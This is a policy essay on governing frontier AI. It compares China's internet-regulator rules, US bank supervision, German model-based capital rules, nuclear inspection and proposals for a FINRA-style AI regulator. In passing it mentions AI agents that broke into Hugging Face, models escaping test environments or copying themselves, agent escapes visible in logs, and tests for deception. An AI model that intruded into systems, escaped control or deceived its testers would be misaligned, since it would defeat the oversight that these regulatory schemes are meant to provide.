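The CAC's generative AI measures went from draft to taking effect in about four months, and its rules on human-like AI took 200 days. The EU's AI Act took more than three years just to get from proposal to adoption. The CAC can also begin with a narrow rule, see how companies respond and write another. Each of its rules covers a particular kind of service, which gives companies clearer instructions than one general law might. However, a popular chatbot may have to comply with four or five sets of rules at once.

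Writing rules quickly has led to some loose drafting. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the July rules for defining terms unclearly, not making clear which companies count as providers, and using too simple a test of who is vulnerable. They suggest separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and would take a user's mental state into account. Chinese scholars can evidently criticise the details of a rule in print, though it would be much riskier to challenge the CAC's authority to make it.

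Courts offer little protection against the CAC's rules. A Chinese judge may decline to apply a departmental rule that conflicts with a law, but cannot annul it. The State Council can annul the rule, but it is part of the same executive as the CAC. The ministries that co-sign the rules are a more practical check, and they act mostly to protect economic growth. Someone who thought the CAC too lenient towards a dangerous model would have no independent body to turn to.

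### Political content and catastrophic risk

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) studied China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, and found that information control was a central goal of all three. The technical standard has the same priority. Its first group of risks is content that violates "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, though it also covers terrorism, violence and pornography. The standard requires at least 50 test questions for each of the eight risks in this group, but only 20 for a risk such as endangering someone's health.

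A company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. A general-purpose model should answer some questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and its answers must be free of the 31 risks. Requiring acceptable answers on these subjects is a more ambitious form of censorship than requiring silence.

The standard does much less about catastrophic risk. It requires two useful security measures, checking a model for hidden backdoors and separating the computers that train it from those that serve users. But none of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape control. A test question about making a pathogen could fall under terrorism or national security, but no rule requires companies to ask one. The tests also examine a model's answers, not actions like those of the agents that broke into Hugging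 Face in July.

A pass mark based on the overall score is also a poor safeguard against rare disasters. If 50 of a company's 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gave harmful answers only to those 25 would score 97.5% and pass. A 2.5% failure rate may be tolerable for insults or bad medical advice, but a single complete answer about a weapon could cause a catastrophe.

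The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. In September 2025, a non-binding framework published under the CAC's guidance discussed loss of control over AI and its potential to help with weapons of mass destruction. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that a state-led safety benchmark begun in 2026 addresses more ordinary problems, such as data leaks and false answers.

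Two other ministries, commerce and science, made the most specific proposal on dangerous capabilities. On 16 October 2026 they proposed banning the export of AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Exporters of frontier models would need a licence. Colville reports that one way a model would qualify as frontier is by being trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure that California uses. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The controls would also protect Chinese technology from foreign competitors, and they would not stop a company from releasing the same model in China.

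These ministries, too, acted before their rule was final. They opened the draft to a month of comments but required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export list, and suggests that officials want the data to help them decide what to license.

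A statute could close some of these gaps. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023), but none has followed. On 3 November 2026 an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said the commission was speeding up legislation to cover models from development to use. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, developers would have to be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, while transition periods and trial schemes for particular industries would ease the burden. The CAC could extend its own rules to unreleased models sooner, but without a statute, the largest fine it could set for a developer that hid a dangerous model would be 200,000 yuan.

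## Bank supervision as a model for AI

US bank supervisors, like China's internet regulator, devised many of their own tools, but the bank supervisors had much stronger statutes to build on. They combine access to a company's private information with wide discretion to act on it. Wills wants governments to supervise frontier AI developers in the same way.

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks. The Federal Reserve oversees the holding companies that own banks, as well as state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits, oversees the other state-chartered banks. State banking departments also supervise state-chartered banks. Because a bank picks its charter, it has some choice of supervisor.

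### From examination to formal order

Since 1864, federal law has let examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A 1991 statute requires an on-site examination of each insured bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners read internal documents, review loans and meet managers. At the largest banks, this work is nearly continuous. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of eight large holding companies.

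Examinations used to focus on the quality of the loans a bank held that day. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes how supervisors began in the 1990s to look more closely at how banks manage risk, including their governance and the models they use to predict losses.

An examination ends in a rating called CAMELS, after the six things it covers: capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything), asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each one from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank an overall score. All the scores are confidential. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that the rating affects a bank's insurance premium and whether it may open branches or merge with another bank.

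When examiners conclude, for example, that a bank's model underestimates losses on office buildings, they usually start with a private demand, called a "matter requiring attention", that describes the flaw and sets a timetable. The bank writes a plan, which the examiners approve and then track. If the bank is too slow, the agency can restrict its dividends or acquisitions, or issue a public order backed by fines. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after the bank's staff had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' consent. The limit lasted more than seven years.

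Supervisors also run stress tests to estimate how much a large bank would lose in a severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold.

### Who created each tool

| Tool | Origin | Does the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to examine a bank and question its officers | Statute (1864 for national banks) | No |
| Regular on-site examinations | Statute (1991) | No |
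| CAMELS ratings | Supervisors (1979), though later statutes rely on them | No |
| Matters requiring attention | Supervisors | No |
| Cease-and-desist orders | Statute (1966) | Yes |
| Stress tests of large banks | Supervisors (2009), then statute (2010) | Yes, in summary |

No statute specifically provides for matters requiring attention, the tool supervisors use most. Banks comply because the agency could otherwise lower their rating or bring formal proceedings over an "unsafe or unsound practice". Congress never defined that phrase, so supervisors have been able to step in before a bank lost money or broke a specific rule.

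The same freedom let officials put pressure on banks privately. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC asked several banks to pause activities involving crypto-assets, and its letters became public only after a lawsuit. Crypto companies complained that officials were shutting them out of banking without a published rule or a decision they could appeal.

In 2025 the agencies began to narrow their own tools. They stopped judging banks on "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity, for instance about a customer, would hurt the bank. In October the OCC and FDIC proposed to define an unsafe or unsound practice largely by whether it was likely to cause material financial harm, and to put a similar limit on matters requiring attention. In November the Federal Reserve published instructions for its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation.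 It also planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. From January 2026 the OCC dropped the community bank examination requirements that came from its own policies rather than from law.

None of these steps needed a vote in Congress. An AI statute that granted only a right to inspect and a power to fine would have the same weakness, because officials would have to invent the steps in between and their successors could withdraw them. The legislature could instead write those steps into the statute, including a written finding, a deadline, a right for the company to reply and a route of appeal. That would also make private demands harder to abuse. Without such limits, officials could use private demands to change how a chatbot answers political questions as easily as to make a company better protect its model's weights.

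### The case for supervising AI developers

Wills thinks supervision suits fields in which companies know more than the government and the technology changes quickly. His proposed ban on unsupervised large training runs would bring developers into the system. They would then report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information when something worried them, and could observe internal meetings.

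At first, supervisors might mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Officials could therefore learn about the technology before writing detailed rules for it.

Supervision would also apply to unreleased models, which many current laws cover poorly. An Australian supervisor with access to OpenAI's incident records could have learned of the Medicare breach much sooner, provided the company had noticed it.

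Wills concedes several drawbacks besides excessive deference and a widening scope. Supervisors with wide discretion may treat companies arbitrarily, and companies may struggle to know how to comply. Overzealous supervisors could block useful products. Their files would also attract hackers, since one office might hold the secrets of every leading developer. Officials could reduce that danger by testing models on the developers' premises without taking copies away.

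Bank supervision has some safeguards against examiners deferring to the banks they oversee. Agencies rotate examiners between banks, and federal law makes a large bank's senior examiner wait a year before taking a job there. California removed a comparable waiting period for AI auditors from its bill before passing it.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills sets a demanding test for using supervision: no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. He believes frontier AI meets this test. But the EU and California have only recently begun to enforce fixed duties on developers, so the claim that such duties can't achieve the aim is still a prediction. Supervision also needs staff who can understand what developers show them, and even the EU AI Office has few.

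### Regulating the company or the model

A supervisor gets to know a company over years, even as its products change. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should also target companies. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever the size of its models.

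One objection is that training compute, which laws usually use to set thresholds, is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved on earlier models partly by spending more computing power on each answer. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill vetoed that month. Legislators would also have to decide what to count when, for example, a developer uses one model to generate training data for another or restarts a failed training run from a saved copy.

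If a law referred directly to dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons might work with a weaker model that has that knowledge.

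One argument for supervising AI developers like banks is that a widely used AI system is more like a financial product than a medicine. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can reasonably judge it as a product. But a bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The safety of an AI system similarly depends on how well its developer monitors it and responds to new attacks.

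Targeting companies also makes disclosure simpler. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, so officials wouldn't have to decide whether an update created a "new" model.

A company might try to escape the spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. They have a weaker answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models. A company spending $100 million a year would fall outside their sample law even if its model could help someone make a pathogen. They admit they have no very good solution, though they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

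Their argument doesn't require bank-style supervision, because the same threshold could trigger anything from public reporting to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants. The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches, with thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. It began doing so in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The plant must give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as its own employees. The inspectors watch the control room, walk around the equipment and read maintenance records. The NRC normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the staff.

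In 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected that Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had cracks in parts that passed through its reactor lid. They drafted an order to shut it for inspection by the end of the year, but the operator asked for more time and the NRC agreed to mid-February. After the shutdown, workers discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid at one spot, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to limit the operator's costs. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout, but their presence did not prevent the delay.

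Stationing an inspector at an AI company would probably be less useful than stationing one at a reactor. An inspector can see a leaking pipe, but an AI agent's escape may show up only in computer logs, which officials could read from elsewhere. The OCC stations examiners at the largest banks, while British supervisors usually work from their own offices. For AI developers, continuous access to incident records and internal test results might matter more than having inspectors permanently on site, and officials could visit for work on unreleased models. Since only a few companies train the most capable models, a government could afford a team for each.

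### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

The effects of bank supervision are hard to measure because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. Simply comparing banks that receive more attention with those that receive less would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle and colleagues addressed this problem by using the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, which have stayed the same since the early twentieth century.

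At the end of 2014, the largest bank holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank of that size was therefore the biggest concern for supervisors in St Louis but would have been a minor one in New York. One study compared banks near the top of their district with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. Staff time records from 2006 to 2014 showed that the top banks received more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict.

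The banks that received more supervisory attention had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which the researchers equate to holding another 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The difference in risk was larger during downturns. The more closely supervised banks were no less profitable and didn't grow significantly more slowly.

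The results support Wills's hope that supervision can reduce risk without holding back an industry, but they have limits. The three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is itself a supervisor. Their method excludes the very largest banks, which have no suitable match elsewhere, and can't show which supervisory actions helped. The top banks in a district might also face weaker competition, which could make them safer regardless of supervision. An AI supervisor would also start with much less knowledge, because bank examiners have seen thousands of loans go bad and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

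### The same rules under different supervisors

Who supervises a bank also matters. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have alternated in examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed by law. Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation to compare how the two types of examiner rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Because the schedule didn't depend on a bank's health, federal examiners should have been no more likely than state examiners to arrive in a bad year.

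Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. State examiners gave more upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The difference was largest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgment. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits, but their lending didn't slow.

Leniency appears to have done harm, as states whose examiners were most lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures. The researchers found that state examiners undid federal downgrades and were most lenient when the local economy was weak, just when thorough checks mattered most. They therefore rejected the explanation that the two types of examiner were usefully dividing the work, with a quick check followed by a thorough one.

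Local unemployment was the strongest predictor of a state's leniency, and shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. This is somewhat reassuring about regulators who may later work in industry, though AI companies can offer far larger salaries than the small banks that made up most of the sample.

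Concern for the local economy could easily affect AI regulation. A government may be less willing to restrict a developer that employs its voters or is building a data centre in a poor region. Giving enforcement to a larger jurisdiction, as the EU did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Periodic reviews by officials from another jurisdiction might expose leniency, provided the local regulator couldn't quietly reverse their findings.

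### Banks that calculated their own risk

Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to help work out how much capital they needed. For each borrower, a bank estimated the probability of default, the chance that the borrower would fail to repay within a year. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve every model, but many banks had more than 100, with thousands of settings between them.

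Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined German loan records up to 2012. Banks moved their loans to the new system gradually, as supervisors approved their models. A company could therefore have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of default, where the estimate affected one bank's capital requirement but not yet the other's.

Banks' estimates of default probability were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. For a typical borrower, a bank whose estimate didn't affect its capital would report a default probability of 0.38%, while a bank whose estimate did would report about 0.30%. The lower estimates reduced the capital requirement by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. The models also predicted fewer defaults than occurred. If banks had used real default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76%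 more than they held against them.

The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. Banks with the most to gain, such as those short of capital, underestimated risk the most. The gap came mostly from new loans, and Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply. They compare these findings with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

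Frontier developers that set their own safety thresholds and run their own tests, as California's SB 53 allows, are in a similar position. Suppose a developer has promised to adopt costly security measures once its model can complete half of a set of laboratory planning tasks. The model's score may depend on how many attempts it gets, how much expert help it receives and which answers count as correct. If each choice is defensible but slightly favours the company, a model that should have scored 53% could score 47% without anyone falsifying a result.

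The German evidence suggests that honest staff and official approval of the methods may not be enough to prevent this, though it doesn't show that AI developers do it. The problem would also be harder to detect in AI. Loans default often enough for researchers to compare predictions with results, but a developer that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe may look right for years.

A supervisor could reproduce part of the German comparison by asking someone who gains nothing from a low score to test the same model. It could also ask developers to estimate the abilities of each other's released models, although rivals might exaggerate. A common minimum would be simpler. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed that banks could not use their own models to reduce their capital requirements below 72.5% of what the standard method would produce. An AI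 regulator could likewise set a level of danger at which safeguards become compulsory, and let developers depart from it only by being stricter.

### The regulator that banks could leave

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts, savings institutions that specialised in home loans. It depended on fees from these companies, which could move to another regulator by changing their charter. Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue between 2003 and 2008, according to a Senate investigation published in 2011.

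The investigators found that examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years, but the agency did not force the bank to improve its lending. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), whose insurance fund stood to pay if the bank failed, pushed for a lower rating, but the OTS resisted. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

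Companies could also escape scrutiny by switching regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the OTS. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, attribute the move to closer OCC scrutiny of its property valuations and to the Federal Reserve's doubts about some of its riskier mortgages. Hirtle and colleagues cite a study by Rezende, which found that banks switching between national and state charters also typically received a better rating from their new supervisor.

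Congress abolished the OTS in 2011 and gave most of its work to the OCC. Fees alone don't explain its failure, since the NRC also gets most of its budget from the industry, but a nuclear plant can't switch to another regulator. New York's new AI office is closer to the NRC, because a large developer must pay its share to operate frontier models in the state. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could replace a private verifier that was too demanding, which makes those verifiers more like the OTS.

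### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money. The bank invested much of this money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed it on 10 March.

Federal Reserve supervisors had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr and published that April, reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021, examiners had issued six findings on its preparations for a shortage of cash. In August 2022, they started preparing an informal enforcement agreement, but they had not completed it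 when the bank collapsed seven months later.

The review concluded that supervisors had underestimated Silicon Valley Bank's problems as it grew, and had done too little to make it fix the ones they found. The bank was among the largest in its district, and Hirtle and colleagues found that supervisors devote extra time to such banks. More attention may make banks safer on average, but it can't prevent a failure if nobody acts on the problems examiners find.

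The bank had also changed how it measured risk. In 2022 its model showed that it had exceeded an internal limit on interest rate risk. Managers then assumed that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. With that assumption the model no longer showed a breach, although the bank still held the same bonds.

The bank also had influence over its regulation. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress in 2015 to exempt banks of its size from stricter rules. Congress loosened the rules in 2018, and Barr's review found that the Federal Reserve's later changes had weakened supervision. Becker also sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his bank. Directors of these regional banks take no part in supervision, but his position did not help public confidence.

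Supporters of the 2025 changes could argue that 31 findings drew attention away from the bank's most serious danger, interest rate risk. Examiners did not issue a finding on the bank's interest rate modelling until November 2022. But a requirement to show likely financial harm might have made it even harder for them to act in 2021, when the bank was profitable and interest rates were low.

Congress tried to prevent such delays in 1991 by requiring supervisors to take stronger action as a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. This did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, because accounting rules let the bank leave most of the losses on its bonds out of its reported capital. An AI statute could instead tie action to how long a problem has gone unfixed after supervisors report it. For example, if a developer had not fixed a serious security flaw within 90 days, its next release would be blocked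 unless a named official gave written reasons for allowing it. Supervisors would still have discretion, but a developer could no longer gain time by submitting another plan.

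## FINRA and the proposal for an industry-run AI regulator

Most of the people who examine American stockbrokers work for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that the brokers pay for. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them and can expel them, all under the control of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the summer of 2026, Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the US Treasury secretary each backed a similar body for frontier AI.

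### Where FINRA gets its power

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves, and in 1938 Congress extended the arrangement to brokers who traded off the exchanges. Congress expected the SEC to stay in the background. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chair, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounted in August 2026. The brokers' association set up under the 1938 law became FINRA in 2007, when it absorbed the New York Stock Exchange's enforcement staff.

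FINRA's power comes from compulsory membership. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a company can choose which exchange lists its shares, while a brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities. Expulsion therefore usually puts a firm out of business. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of about $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

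FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry. This balance owes much to a Nasdaq scandal. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers there almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC censured FINRA's predecessor in 1996 for failing to police the dealers, who had great influence over it, and made it give outsiders more seats. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), from the little-known website Bureaucracy Times, reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry governors hold the majority again. If the report is right, supporters of an AI version are copying a safeguard that FINRA wants to drop.

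FINRA's rules generally need the SEC's approval. The SEC can also rewrite them, enforce the law against brokers directly, hear appeals from firms that FINRA has punished, and penalise FINRA itself for neglecting its duties. Congress greatly strengthened these powers in 1975, after the self-regulators had performed poorly. According to the Cato Institute, the SEC has since moved from holding its powers in reserve to taking a direct part in regulation.

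### One rule, from proposal to enforcement

Some small brokerages used to repeatedly hire brokers with long records of customer complaints, then close before paying the customers who won claims against them. In May 2019 FINRA published a draft rule on such firms for comment. It filed a revised version with the SEC in November 2020, and the SEC invited a second round of comments. After FINRA amended the text again, the SEC approved it in July 2021, and the rule took effect in January 2022.

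That took about 32 months, including eight for the SEC's part. Thomas, who recommends the model for AI partly because of its speed, writes that a wholesale revision of a rule often takes a few months. Minor changes are much faster because they can take effect on publication, after which the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

Under the rule, FINRA compares each firm's record every year with those of firms of similar size, counting customer complaints, regulatory actions and staff who came from expelled firms. A firm that exceeds the limit can cut staff once to get below it. If FINRA still considers the firm dangerous, it can label it "restricted" and make it deposit money that it can't withdraw without permission. The firm can ask for a quick hearing. If it loses and doesn't deposit the money, FINRA can suspend or cancel its membership. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

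FINRA restricted no firms in the first year it had the power to do so. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn 2026) cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found at least 13 firms that it thought should have been restricted. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes and had only public records. Some firms may also have avoided restriction by dismissing their worst brokers, which would count as a success. Still, FINRA appeared to make little use of a power it had spent years obtaining.

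### What FINRA's record can show

Egan, Matvos and Seru's *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the best-known study of brokers' conduct, used FINRA's public database to follow about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year. Misconduct was also concentrated in certain firms.

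FINRA therefore held the information it needed to identify likely repeat offenders, and many of them kept working. The study can't establish that a government agency would have been stricter, because no comparable group of American brokers answered only to the government. Its measure of misconduct includes some settled customer disputes, which don't always involve wrongdoing, and omits undetected misconduct.

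The database is also incomplete, because brokers can ask arbitrators in FINRA's own dispute system to recommend erasing a complaint. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to offend again, so the system had been erasing useful warnings. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023.

Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, considers its fines too low and says some large firms find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars from time to time than to comply. But public regulators have had comparable failures. The SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and did not uncover his Ponzi scheme, the largest in history.

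The more useful lesson for AI may be that outsiders could do this research, because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories by name. If a private AI regulator kept its findings confidential, it could be just as lenient and outsiders would be unable to measure it.

### The electricity regulator that can order a standard but not write it

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for keeping the power grid running. Congress made such standards binding in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC, can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a specific matter. FERC cannot write the text itself, whereas the SEC may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules.

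An order can work well. After gunmen damaged an electricity substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC delivered it before the deadline, and FERC approved it in November 2014. Orders worked less well for a standard on preparing power plants for extreme cold. FERC approved one version in February 2023 but ordered changes, then approved the next in June 2024 and ordered more. With the SEC's powers, FERC could have written the missing requirements itself.

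Thomas's argument that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response is slightly too strong, since the statute lets FERC act against NERC for disobeying an order. But NERC could obey by submitting a weak draft, and FERC's main remedy would be to ask again.

For AI, Thomas would combine the two approaches. The supervising agency could request a rule by a fixed date and write its own if the SRO's response fell short. Companies would have a reason to act because they would rather draft the rule themselves. A politically motivated agency could use this power to impose its own agenda, particularly since *Trump v. Slaughter* lets presidents dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas would therefore limit the agency to subjects listed in the statute and require it to give reasons that a court could review.

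### From a law student's article to the Treasury

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, made his first proposal in April 2026. He argued that AI developers have a reason to do less safety testing than they think wise, because those that test for longer release their models later and lose customers. If every developer had to follow the same rules, none would lose customers by being careful.

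Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the idea in June, linked to his article, and called the new body a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed on 14 July with an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop a similar plan.

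| | Thomas, July version | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, with 10^26 operations as a first test | Developers whose models reach benchmark scores set by the body | No published definition |
| Funding | A levy on providers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided |
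| Board | Independent members outnumber industry's by two or three | Independent and industry members, in no stated ratio | Mostly independent, with open-source representatives | Not reported |
| Testing before release | Compulsory safety evaluations | Developers declare that they followed their own frameworks; audits against common standards might come later | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, later a compulsory pass | Some form of vetting |
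| Enforcement | Extra tests and lighter penalties from the SRO; suspensions and large fines from the agency | Penalties not specified | Exclusion from the US market once testing is compulsory | Not reported |
| Supervising agency | A new body in the Commerce Department, built from part of CAISI, the federal testing centre | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | Federal, but not named | SEC |

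Thomas revised his plan between April and July. In April he proposed giving each member company a seat on the board, collecting a levy from AI developers, and creating an entirely new supervising agency. By July he preferred that companies elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no single firm could easily push through a rule that suited it. Companies that sell computing power would pay the levy instead and pass it on to their customers.

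The proposals also differ on who decides which companies must join. Thomas leaves this to the supervising agency, because existing members could otherwise set the criteria to suit themselves. Google would let either a federal standards institute or the FARO replace the computing threshold with a test of dangerous capabilities. Hassabis would let the new body decide.

Google's version would require the least of developers at the start. Once a year, an auditor would use a standard set of documents to check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. The company could correct problems before the auditor finalised the report, which would go confidentially to the FARO. The FARO would not have to test models at this stage. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). Google's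 list of precedents is also loose, because it includes the American Medical Association, which doctors don't have to join and which doesn't license them.

Hassabis goes further, proposing a body that would run its own tests for cyber and biological dangers and for signs of deception, using questions developers had not seen. It could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Testing would become compulsory once the method had proved "effective and robust", but he does not specify who would judge that. A body that depends on the companies' money and cooperation might put off the decision. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, who understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear, precise roadmap to a compulsory system.

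Many industry leaders welcomed the essay, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Their support makes legislation easier, though Stigler's theory would also predict it if they expected to control the result. Not every developer wanted an SRO. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block a release from its first day, while Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to certify countries and companies.

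### What became of the Bessent plan

Banks drew Bessent's attention to AI by warning him that advanced models might help attackers disrupt the systems that move money between them, according to Mueller's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (2026). His plan would have given financial firms and AI companies a larger part in setting safety standards, according to the Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan in July, but Trump had not yet seen it.

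The plan would have required Congress to pass a new statute, whichever agency it chose to oversee the AI body. The SEC's authority over self-regulators concerns the securities business, so the SEC could not use it to make OpenAI join. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate to SROs, but he overlooks other examples, including FERC's power over NERC.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still said only that the administration was "reportedly" considering it. Later that month, Bessent told a House committee that large laboratories must not achieve regulatory capture because it would stop innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI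 innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The companies got the voluntary White House Accord instead of a self-regulatory organization, and the administration had announced no FINRA-style regulator by the end of November.

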